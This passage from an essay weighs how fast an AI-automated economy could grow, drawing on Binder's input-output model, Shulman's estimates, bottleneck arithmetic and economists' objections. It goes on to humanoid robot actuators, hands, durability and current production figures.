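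In the fuller model, a planner divides the output of 71 industries between consumption and new equipment, while people consume as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months because they are small industries and the planner can put most of their output back into expanding them. Electricity grows much more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Binder uses electricity to measure the economy's overall size, since every industry needs it.

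If people consume half of output and new equipment starts work after six months, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years, and the next doubling takes 2.3 years. If 30% of output is reinvested and new equipment starts work after a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. By then the economy has built the machinery industries it lacked, and later doublings approach a rate of one per year.

This means total output would take several years to double even if every robot and AI system worked perfectly from the first day. Binder also assumes that investors recognise the opportunity at once, though he accepts that real investors might hesitate and that the first automated building projects might go slowly. He adds that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation before AI can do every job, which would save time. It isn't clear whether the time saved would outweigh the delays.

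An economy that doubles every year grows to 256 times its original size in eight years. If the first doubling instead takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3, with yearly doubling after that, the economy grows to only about 11 times its original size over the same period.

### Shulman's estimate of months

Shulman expects doubling times of months rather than years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues partly from payback times. An industrial robot that costs $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers with a good enough controller, so it would pay for itself in well under a year. The best solar panels already return the energy used to make them in less than a year, and some kinds take about eight months in equatorial deserts.

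He makes the same correction for new factories as Davidson and Hadshar do. The usual figures for solar panels spread the energy used to build the factory over five or ten years of production, so rapid expansion would lengthen the energy payback time. But he expects technical progress to outweigh this. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now. Another tenfold improvement would reduce eight months to less than one, and he thinks energy supply could eventually double every month.

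He also argues from biology that physics allows very fast reproduction. Some cyanobacteria double their numbers in 12 hours, and duckweed doubles in a couple of days. Both gather energy and materials from their surroundings and build complete copies of themselves.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly. Human populations grow by at most about 4% a year, doubling every 17 years, and an industrial economy is more complicated than a human being. Shulman answered that large animals are slow partly because food is scarce. Farm chickens with unlimited feed reach an enormous size in six weeks. People also spend years learning, whereas a new robot can receive a copy of a trained mind.

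The point about learning is good, but the chicken is a poor model for an economy. It grows quickly because farms, mills and lorries bring it food, and it doesn't have to reproduce any of them. Von Neumann's method includes the whole supply chain and gives a doubling time of about a year with present equipment. Duckweed is a better example of a closed system, but it needs only light, water and a few nutrients, and it doesn't make steel or computer chips.

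Wiblin also asked how a world that can barely finish a dozen nuclear plants a year could build thousands every couple of months. Shulman replied that the number of builders would grow along with the number of plants, so an economy a thousand times larger could run a building programme a thousand times larger with no more difficulty than we have with ours. This answers the objection for later doublings but not for the first, when the builders and their equipment are still those of the old economy.

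Shulman estimates a doubling time of months and Binder estimates a year, but they make different assumptions about technology. Binder holds it fixed, while Shulman assumes that huge numbers of AI researchers improve it. They disagree only about how much technology would improve before the physical economy had grown much, which the section "Whether growth would speed up later, and what would finally stop it" covers.

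### Testing the assumptions

Binder thinks it is cautious to assume production methods from 2017, because companies chose them when labour was expensive and investors were patient. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he estimates the effect of letting an automated economy choose again from existing methods. It wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs in vehicles. Removing these shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5, and he is more confident in this change than in the others.

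The economy could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If output doubles every year, the economy grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so most of the machine's working life hardly matters. Finally, the economy could return to methods that use more workers and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers might suit an economy with plentiful robots better than a modern mill with five workers and far more equipment. Binder estimates that such changes together would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

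The shorter end of that range is doubtful. Only 97 of the 398 industries have products similar enough to compare with any of the older tables, and even steel has changed since 1947. Factories that make AI chips or precision gears may need modern steel. But the old tables show that today's methods aren't the fastest for an economy that can manufacture its workers.

The assumption that no work needs people is much more favourable to fast growth. Binder assumes AI that can do every job in these industries, and his calculation is not evidence that anyone will build it. "How one slow input can hold back the rest" covers the case where some tasks are hard to automate. The cost of automation is also uncertain. Binder took his figure for the computing power of a human brain from an estimate with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. He writes in his article that robots and chips costing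 ten times as much would not slow growth significantly, but the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* contradict this. With round-the-clock shifts, a tenfold increase in both costs lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5. Growth would be 40% slower than in his central case, though still extremely fast by present standards.

Somebody also has to want all this equipment. One reader of the series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that countries could compete in an arms race, or that people might want to remake the world to suit an ideology, and neither aim has an obvious limit. Binder argues that competition would push owners to reinvest. If one country reinvests everything and an equal rival reinvests half, the first has about twice the rival's output after two years. Rivals who fear one another therefore have a reason to invest heavily, but people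 content with what they had could choose to grow slowly. A commentator who shared Moorhouse's (2026) podcast episode, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which is true of any maximum growth rate.

If each industry made a single product, the maximum growth rate would be the same whether inputs and outputs were measured in dollars or in tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Prices would certainly change if machines became abundant, but in this case that would not affect the rate. If the price of machines doubles in the two-industry example, a dollar of materials needs $3.00 of machinery instead of $1.50, but a dollar of machines needs only half as many dollars of materials. These changes cancel, so *g* is still 0.68.

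Errors in the doubling-time estimate come from how old equipment is valued and from averaging. Official capital figures deduct for wear and age, so a ten-year-old press may count at half its original price. If it still stamps as many parts as a new one, the figures understate how much equipment a new factory needs. If the true requirement were 50% higher throughout the economy, growth would be about a third slower.

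The model has 398 industries, but its figures for equipment per dollar of output are averages for only about 70 broader groups, which hide differences within each group. Chip plants, for example, get the same figure as electronics manufacturing as a whole. A reader of the series suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could expand chip production early to make up for long delays. He also said that he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that a chip shortage could be hidden inside a larger sector of his model.

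## How one slow input can hold back the rest

One of Binder's readers suggested that chips could be scarce enough to slow everything else. They would then be the kind of bottleneck that premise 5 rules out, which is an input that production needs, that other inputs can't easily replace, and whose supply grows more slowly than the rest of the economy. Once such an input runs short, total output can grow faster than its supply only if users find ways to need less of it per unit of output.

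Many obstacles to growth are not bottlenecks, and an economy can overcome some of them by putting in more effort. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, according to Binder, so if ore became three times as hard to extract, the economy would put about 3% of its effort into mining and grow slightly more slowly.

A one-time delay postpones growth without changing its rate. An economy that doubles every year but starts three years late will always be an eighth of the size it would have been. It will still reach any given size, three years later. A delay that recurs with each new factory is more serious because it lowers the growth rate.

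A final kind of limit is fixed by physics. Carnot's theorem, for example, sets the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. With steam at 600°C and cooling water at 27°C, that share is about 66%, and better engineering cannot raise it. But the theorem does not limit how many power stations an economy can build.

Whether a task is a bottleneck also depends on what is supposed to grow. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines bottleneck work as work that must expand without limit, or become infinitely valuable, for output to grow without limit. He suggests energy, logistics and science as examples. He calls other work "supplementary" and suggests that hospitality, crafts and the work of judges may belong there, since an economy could keep growing without more of them. Binder similarly argues that an economy can build more steelworks whether or not AI can replace doctors,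 lawyers and babysitters.

### The arithmetic of a slow task

Suppose a product takes one hour of work. A share *s* of that hour goes on tasks that stay at their old pace and that nothing can replace, while everything else becomes *a* times faster. The product now takes (1 − *s*)/*a* + *s* hours, so output relative to today is

1 / ((1 − *s*)/*a* + *s*)

| Share of work that stays slow | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
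|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel. The ceiling is 1/*s*, because even if all the other work took no time, the slow part would still take *s* hours.

These figures are more optimistic than they look, because they assume that people can move to the slow work. In a workshop where 19 people make parts and one inspects them, machines might take over making the parts. The workshop could then ship 20 times as much if all 19 people can learn to inspect, but no more than before if only the original inspector is qualified.

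### When other inputs can partly fill in

A workshop short of inspectors could also check one part in ten, or buy machines that make fewer mistakes. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, users cut their relative use of it by σ%. When σ is zero, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, as in the formula above. When σ is below one, a fixed supply of one input limits output, however much the others grow. This limit disappears when σ is one or more.

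Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the debate for the research group Epoch AI, work out the ceiling when workers and equipment can all move to the remaining tasks. In terms of σ, it is

(1/*s*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the case in which nothing moves:

(1/*s*)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The first ceiling is 1/*s* times the second, because moving everyone to the remaining tasks puts 1/*s* times as many people on each of them.

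| Share that stays slow | σ | Ceiling if people and equipment can move | Ceiling if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 400 | 20 |
| 30% | 0 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 11 | 3.3 |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, but these measure substitution between labour and capital. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for substitution between tasks, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, and use 0.3 instead. They also note that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would probably have spent a rising share on them. This is good evidence about computers as tools, but weaker evidence about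 computers that can do a whole job.

### Why economists expect slower growth

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, became so efficient that people now spend little of their income on food and much more on services whose efficiency has hardly improved. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and conclude that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over nearly all tasks, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the machines' products have become so cheap.

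They cite computing as a warning. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly and economic growth has not sped up. A superintelligence that improved only mental work might likewise have a modest direct effect on output, because production also needs physical work. To have a larger effect, it would have to invent better physical methods or, as in Binder's argument, control robots.

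Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did cognitive work worth a third of GDP with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth, assuming nobody changes jobs. If everyone whose work AI had taken over could do the remaining work equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of growth over time do let workers move, but growth still accelerates slowly because machines take over the remaining tasks only gradually. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, a doubling time of about seven years. It then explodes before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls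 to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5% a year.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also concludes that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". Binder's yearly doubling is consistent with this, because it assumes that AI can do every job in industry. The disagreement is about how soon that could be true. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case, mainly because the blogger thinks automation will come earlier.

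Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes two more specific objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. New ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. The model also has no digital workers that investors can multiply, so the slow growth of the human workforce holds back the whole economy. Both objections are reasonable, though Coey concedes that he hasn't built a better model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

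Fast growth also needs a large supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They examined nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, and found none decisive. They complain that many objections come without an estimate of how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. Still, they give widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century only about a 50% chance.

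The shares of work in all these formulas are also less reliable than they seem. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell described a colleague who had to write him an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI system could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. Automating that half of the work would have saved her no time until AI could also take the call. Trammell concludes that the benefits of automation may arrive later than such models predict, and then more suddenly.

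### Moving people to the remaining work

Binder responds to the bottleneck argument by saying that people freed from other tasks can do the ones that machines can't. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and he expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then.

The 20-fold figure is the same ceiling as in the first table, so Binder and the economists agree on the arithmetic. His reply adds how long it would take to reach that ceiling. Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, or 4.3 years at one doubling a year, and about nine years with the slower start that Binder's model predicts. That is a long time for AI research at its present pace, but AI may still be unable to do the last tasks by then.

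The reply also requires people to change jobs very quickly. Each time output doubles, the remaining tasks need twice as many people. If those tasks start with 5% of the American labour force of about 165 million, they employ about 8.25 million people. After four doublings they would need 132 million, and 66 million of those would have to start within the final year. That might be possible for work that needs little training, such as unpacking boxes, but many kinds of medicine and engineering take six years to train for, so the new workers would arrive long after the economy needed them.

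Restrepo's model ranges from a single skill that suits every job to a separate skill for each kind of work. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, find that slow industries hold back the American economy only a little if workers and equipment can move freely between industries. But they forecast a much smaller change, with AI adding at most 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, so people would have more time to change industries.

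More workers can't fix some shortages. A million retrained accountants can't create a deep-water harbour, make a hostile town vote for a chemical plant or get the result of a five-year test in one year. In these cases the scarce input is land, permission or time, so there may be no 20-fold margin.

Checking AI's work might be another exception. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, human oversight of the last 1% will limit total output. If anyone could do the checking, output could still grow to 100 times today's level. The limit would be far lower if only a few experts could judge the work, and perhaps no human could if AI systems became much more capable than their supervisors.

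### What has to take its time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* what would still limit a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last result. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and legal rules, people's wishes and physics all rule out some actions.

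Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, which is about ten times faster. By the formula above, ten times would be the maximum speed-up if a tenth of the work stayed at its old pace. He also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, such as by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on live animals.

Money can shorten some experiments too. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 100 heart attacks, and 1% of patients have one each year. With 2,500 patients it takes about four years, and with 10,000 it takes one. But if doctors want to know whether the drug still works after five years, they have to wait five years however many patients they recruit.

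Construction has a similar mix. Builders commonly test concrete for strength 28 days after pouring it. An engineer who tries one new mixture at a time needs 16 weeks for four rounds of tests, while one who tries 100 at once might need only one four-week round. Going below four weeks would take a faster test or a different material. Crews can work at night and factories can make whole sections in advance, but builders still have to lay the foundations before they put up the walls.

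These limits affect invention more than copying. Binder's economy builds more factories of existing kinds, so it needs few experiments. Construction delays slow it, but it still doubles in well under two years. A plan that relied on new materials or untested reactors to grow faster would have to wait for experimental results.

### Permits, institutions and rivals

Rules and habits can take even longer to change than physical processes, such as curing concrete, take to finish. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while regulation and safety risks keep clinical trials slow. They criticise people who stop there without asking whether testing can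 become faster, perhaps with more simulation or different regulators.

Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how long such changes would take. Their argument is strongest where millions of people have to adopt new ways of working, as in hospitals or schools. A company that owned an automated factory would have fewer people to persuade, but it would still need a site, a power connection and permission to build. Governments can also create bottlenecks on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a law that bars AI from hospitals and courtrooms without adequate human supervision.

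Binder argues that competition would weaken such limits. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighbouring state, and if the United States refused the technology while China accepted it, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, so a country that holds back falls further behind each year. Companies would press for looser rules for the same reason.

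Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation of AI is unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether, and there is some historical support for this. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. They think limits on AI would resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but hasn't stopped it.

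But Britain was trying to stop other countries from building factories, which is much harder than refusing permission for a factory at home. A permissive country also has to make or import robots, chips and machine tools, and the few countries that produce them could refuse to sell.

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That is fair for a forecast of the date, but the delay matters much more for whether one system could outgrow everyone else. In three years, an economy that doubles annually can grow eightfold, governments can pass laws, and rivals can start building.

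### A test for any proposed bottleneck

Three questions help to judge a claim that some input will stop rapid growth.

1. Does production need it? Babysitters fail this test if the aim is more machinery. A building permit passes wherever the authorities enforce the law.
2. Can something replace it, and at what cost? Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. He calculates that replacing all fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. That is a heavy cost, but not a stop.
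3. How fast can its supply grow? An office that approves 100 factories a year can't keep up with builders who double their output annually, unless it changes its rules or its staffing.

The answers also give a rough date for the shortage. Suppose spare capacity and more careful use could stretch today's supply to support *m* times today's output. If the economy doubles every *T* years and the supply of the input doubles every *B* years, where *B* is longer than *T*, the input starts to hold growth back after

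*t* = log₂(*m*) / (1/*T* − 1/*B*)

With *m* = 4, *T* = 1 and *B* = 4, this is about 2.7 years. After that, the economy doubles every four years unless someone finds a substitute for the input or a faster way to make it. An automated economy would need electricity, AI chips and the precision gears in robot joints. None of these has an easy substitute today, so their values of *m* and *B* matter most.

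## Robot joints, motors and hands, and how fast they can be made

Binder's yearly doubling assumes $30,000 robots that can do any physical job in industry. Today's humanoid robots are close to that price but far less capable. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the parts for a humanoid built in China cost about $35,000 in 2025. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of the parts and limit what a robot can lift, how long it lasts and how many robots factories can make.

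### How an electric joint works

An electric motor turns fast but weakly, whereas a joint has to turn slowly and strongly. The reducer, the precision gearing between them, trades speed for torque, or turning force. Suppose a robot holds a 10 kg box at arm's length, 60 cm from its shoulder. Ignoring the weight of the arm, the torque on the shoulder is

10 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 59 newton-metres

A motor that produces 0.6 newton-metres can hold the box through a 100-to-1 reducer, if friction is small. If the motor spins at 3,000 revolutions a minute, the shoulder turns at 30, or half a turn a second.

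The joint also needs bearings, which carry the load while letting the parts turn, and an encoder, which measures the angle so that the controller can correct it. A typical humanoid has 20 to 30 or more actuators, compared with six or seven for an industrial robot arm, according to *Physical AI*, a guide for policymakers (VerWey, 2026).

Designers mix three kinds of reducer. A strain wave gear presses a thin, flexible toothed ring against a rigid one. It is expensive, but it suits wrists and fingers because it is compact and has almost no play. Planetary gearboxes, in which small gears circle a central one, carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers, in which a disc rolls inside a ring of pins, are common in elbows, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026).

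Torque per kilogram matters because each joint has to carry the joints beyond it. A heavier motor in the elbow requires a stronger one in the shoulder, which puts more load on the hips. A higher gear ratio gets more torque from the same motor but slows the joint. It also makes the joint harder to push back, because the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, rises with the square of the ratio. At 100 to 1, that inertia is 10,000 times what it would be without gears, so an arm that bumps into something doesn't easily give way.

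Heat sets another limit. A motor's torque is proportional to the current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A robot holding a box motionless does no mechanical work, so all the electricity its motors use turns into heat inside its sealed limbs. A robot may therefore be able to hold a load for ten seconds but not for ten minutes.

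These problems are worst in small joints. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that electric actuators scale down very poorly. Halving every dimension of a motor leaves a quarter of the magnet surface acting at half the radius, so the motor produces at most an eighth of the torque. Human fingers partly avoid this problem because the muscles that do most of the gripping are in the forearm and pull on tendons.

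Nobody knows how long these joints would last in hard use. Interesting Engineering points out that manufacturers have no field data covering several years, because no humanoid has worked continuously for that long. In one of the best-documented trials, robots from the American company Figure worked for 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. A robot that worked around the clock, as Binder assumes, would reach 1,250 hours in 52 days. In October 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla still had to make sure its humanoid, Optimus, didn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

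Robots that lasted only a year would be tolerable in Binder's economy, but ones that lasted only a month would take up too much of its output. Robots make up 1.4% of output when the economy grows fastest. If their number is then growing by 70% a year while 10% wear out each year, cutting their average life to a year would mean making about twice as many, which would take up about 3% of output. Cutting it to a month would raise that share to about 22%.

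### Human hands and robot hands

An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, and a strong man can lift 50 kg. Inference Magazine compares this with 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow Dexterous Hand. Both are older designs, so the best robot hands of 2026 may be stronger.

The difference in touch is larger. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, most densely packed near the fingertips. A newer hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 touch sensors, about one for every 180 receptors in a human hand. People use this sense constantly without noticing, for example when they start a nut on a thread they can't see or tighten their grip on a glass that has begun to slip.

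Hands were still Tesla's main hardware problem in October 2026. Lambert reports that a Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears that weren't yet reliable enough. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal the way human skin does.

Robots can do useful work with existing hands if the task is narrow. At BMW, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at about 72 an hour. In parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations achieve about 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions, according to The Robot Report, but specialised sorting machines reach between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. VerWey writes that industrial robots that work well with boxes and car parts fail badly with soft, stretchy materials such as cloth.

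### What a perfect controller could do with today's robots

A robot may be clumsy because of a poor body or a poor controller. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, helps to show which is the cause, because the controller is then as intelligent as a human.

Binder expects robots to proliferate once AI can do human cognitive work. Operating a robot from a distance is a kind of remote work, so he thinks an AI that could do all other remote work could probably do this too. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar argument in a comment on Inference Magazine's article. People learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, he wrote, so if AI systems can't do at least as well, they didn't come from a true intelligence explosion. On this view, better robot-control research isn't needed first, because the AI can operate the robot directly.

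Remote operators have used a student-built robot with about $30,000 of parts, and without touch-sensitive fingers, to vacuum a room, make coffee, empty a dishwasher, wash and fold laundry, make a bed and cook a meal. Since no robot on the market does all this reliably by itself, much of the present shortfall must come from control rather than hardware. But a video of a successful attempt doesn't show how often the robot failed or how long it would last doing this work.

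The scarcity of teleoperated robots is good evidence that robots are slow or expensive, but weaker evidence that they are incapable. Even if robot bodies were good enough for a firm to hire an operator in a poor country to control a robot in a rich one, the firm might not save money. Suppose a $35,000 robot lasts 5,000 hours, which costs $7 an hour, and the operator earns $4 an hour. If the robot works at half human speed, an hour's worth of human work costs $22, slightly more than the about $20 an hour earned by an American manual worker on $40,000 a year. If an AI controller that cost $1 an hour replaced the operator, the same work would cost $16.

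Commercial use may soon provide a better test. In *Humanoid robot production surges*, an article based on research by the firm Interact Analysis, Wang (2026) expects the first truly commercial humanoids to be remote-controlled and used in dangerous work and in regions with large wage gaps.

Even skilled operators can't make a robot stronger, cooler or more durable than its parts allow, and they usually feel little of what its fingers touch. An AI controller could read every sensor directly, react without a network delay and practise for longer than any person. A robot body can therefore do at least as much as human operators achieve with it. Denain and Rivière cite the company Physical Intelligence, whose software does high-precision work with simple grippers. Cameras and changes in motor current can replace some of the missing sense of touch, but they can't show whether a hidden clip has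 closed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, is much more pessimistic. He argues that humanoids make economic sense only if they can handle objects as well as people do. He says nobody has built jointed fingers with the force, toughness and working life that industry needs. He also says researchers have no collection of touch data comparable to those for speech and images. The lack of data would matter less to a superintelligence that could learn from little practice, but his objection about fingers would still apply.

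The evidence supports Byrnes best on slow work with solid objects in plain view, which includes much warehouse and factory work. Brooks has the stronger case on work done by feel, on heavy gripping and on anything that has to run for years without repair. A superintelligence could make some tasks easier for robots by redesigning products, for example by replacing hidden clips with bolts that a camera can see. That would help more in new factories than in repairing the billions of existing products designed for human hands.

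### Better bodies and slow tests

Better hardware is possible, and researchers are trying many approaches at once. Inference Magazine describes a British programme run by the research agency ARIA that supports about a dozen of these approaches. One group is developing a skin whose conductivity depends on the force applied to it. Another is stacking layers of liquid droplets that contract like muscle when a current flows. Others want to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets, or to use clutches so that one gearbox can drive several joints.

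The magazine argues that very capable AI would help with this research but wouldn't eliminate the physical tests. A simulation might find a good sensor layout, but it would only imperfectly predict how a new skin would hold up under a month of intense use. Figure found faults in its robots' forearms and wrists only after the robots had worked at BMW, and then redesigned those parts.

As with drug trials, testing more designs at once wouldn't show any sooner which ones would fail in their third year. A system in a hurry might not need to know that, and could test each design for only a month. It could then get through up to 12 rounds of design in a year if it built each set of prototypes while testing the previous one. Physical research of this kind seems more likely to delay a system by one or several years than to limit it permanently, though nobody has measured how much AI would shorten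 the delay.

### How many robots factories make now

The research firm Omdia estimates that companies made just over 13,000 humanoids in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Denain and Rivière put the number at about 16,000, and Wang puts it at more than 20,000.

The counts for 2026 differ even more. For the first half of the year, two research firms put worldwide shipments at 19,100 and 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments at over 40,000 (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). For the whole year, China's industry ministry expects the country to produce more than 100,000 (China.org.cn, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026),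 while Counterpoint Research (2026) expects just over 50,000 worldwide. The firms and officials may be counting different machines, since some Chinese companies sell small robots for homes and shows.

Output is rising fast by any of these counts. Counterpoint's forecast is 3.1 times its figure for 2025, a doubling time of just over seven months. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, built its 10,000th robot in March 2026. It had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

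Production of cheap consumer robots can grow faster still. PrimeBOT, whose robots start at about $3,000, went from 5,000 built to 10,000 in 14 days, as Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports. This doubled its total output to date, which is much easier than doubling its rate of production. But 5,000 robots in two weeks is a rate of about 130,000 a year, so small robots can clearly be made in large numbers.

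Few of these machines replace workers. More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories were still running trials. The current growth shows that companies can make humanoids quickly, but not that they can make ones with good enough hands and a long enough working life for factories.

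Tesla is trying to make a more capable robot, but progress has been slow. In January 2025 Musk said the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he spoke of "several hundred", according to *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (IBTimes Australia). Tesla started production on a high-volume line in October 2026, but its quarterly report gave no figures for output, orders or revenue (Yi, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Customers outside Tesla will have to wait until about the end of 2027.

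The new line is in the space where Tesla used to build two of its car models, so it also tests how fast a car plant can switch to robots. Tesla cleared out the old equipment in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and by October it had installed most of the equipment needed to make a million robots a year. But Musk expects reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, to take at least another year. The design is still changing in places, and any of the robot's roughly 10,000 different parts can hold up the rest. A superintelligence might be much better than Tesla at finishing a design, but the reliability tests would still take time.

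### What limits a rapid expansion

Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. The first delay would come from building new factories. A company in a hurry could build one in six to nine months in China, but would need two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant would take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

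The supply of parts would then limit production. Cameras, batteries and wiring are not an obstacle at this scale, because other industries already buy them in enormous quantities. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of scarcer parts could supply if robot makers bought all of it.

| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
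| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,500,000 |

The limit in the top row is the world output of planetary reducers, about 3 million a year, divided by the six that each robot of this design uses. Other machines need these reducers too, so the real limit is lower. Doubling the supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers would raise the limit only to a million robots a year, at which point strain wave gears would run out. A manufacturer would have to expand half a dozen specialised industries together.

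Experts disagree about how hard it would be to scale up production of robot joint parts. Interesting Engineering quotes the consultancy McKinsey as saying that strain wave gears are "structurally harder to scale" than electronics, because they need tight tolerances, special tools and lengthy customer approval. McKinsey also warns that very few suppliers make planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push. Denain and Rivière are more optimistic, because reducers need accuracy only to micrometres, while computer chips need it to nanometres, and can be made without clean rooms. They expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and they think a surge could raise it 10 to 30 times.

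Present expansion plans are modest by that standard. Leaderdrive, the leading Chinese maker of strain wave gears, is investing in capacity for another million a year. The table implies 12 per robot, so this would be enough for about 83,000 more humanoids a year. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière's design has fairly simple hands, and they estimate that complex ones could triple the number of reducers in each robot. Existing suppliers may not have the right machines to make the small reducers these hands need.

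Denain and Rivière also looked at how production changed in earlier emergencies. The last column of the table gives their growth rates as doubling times.
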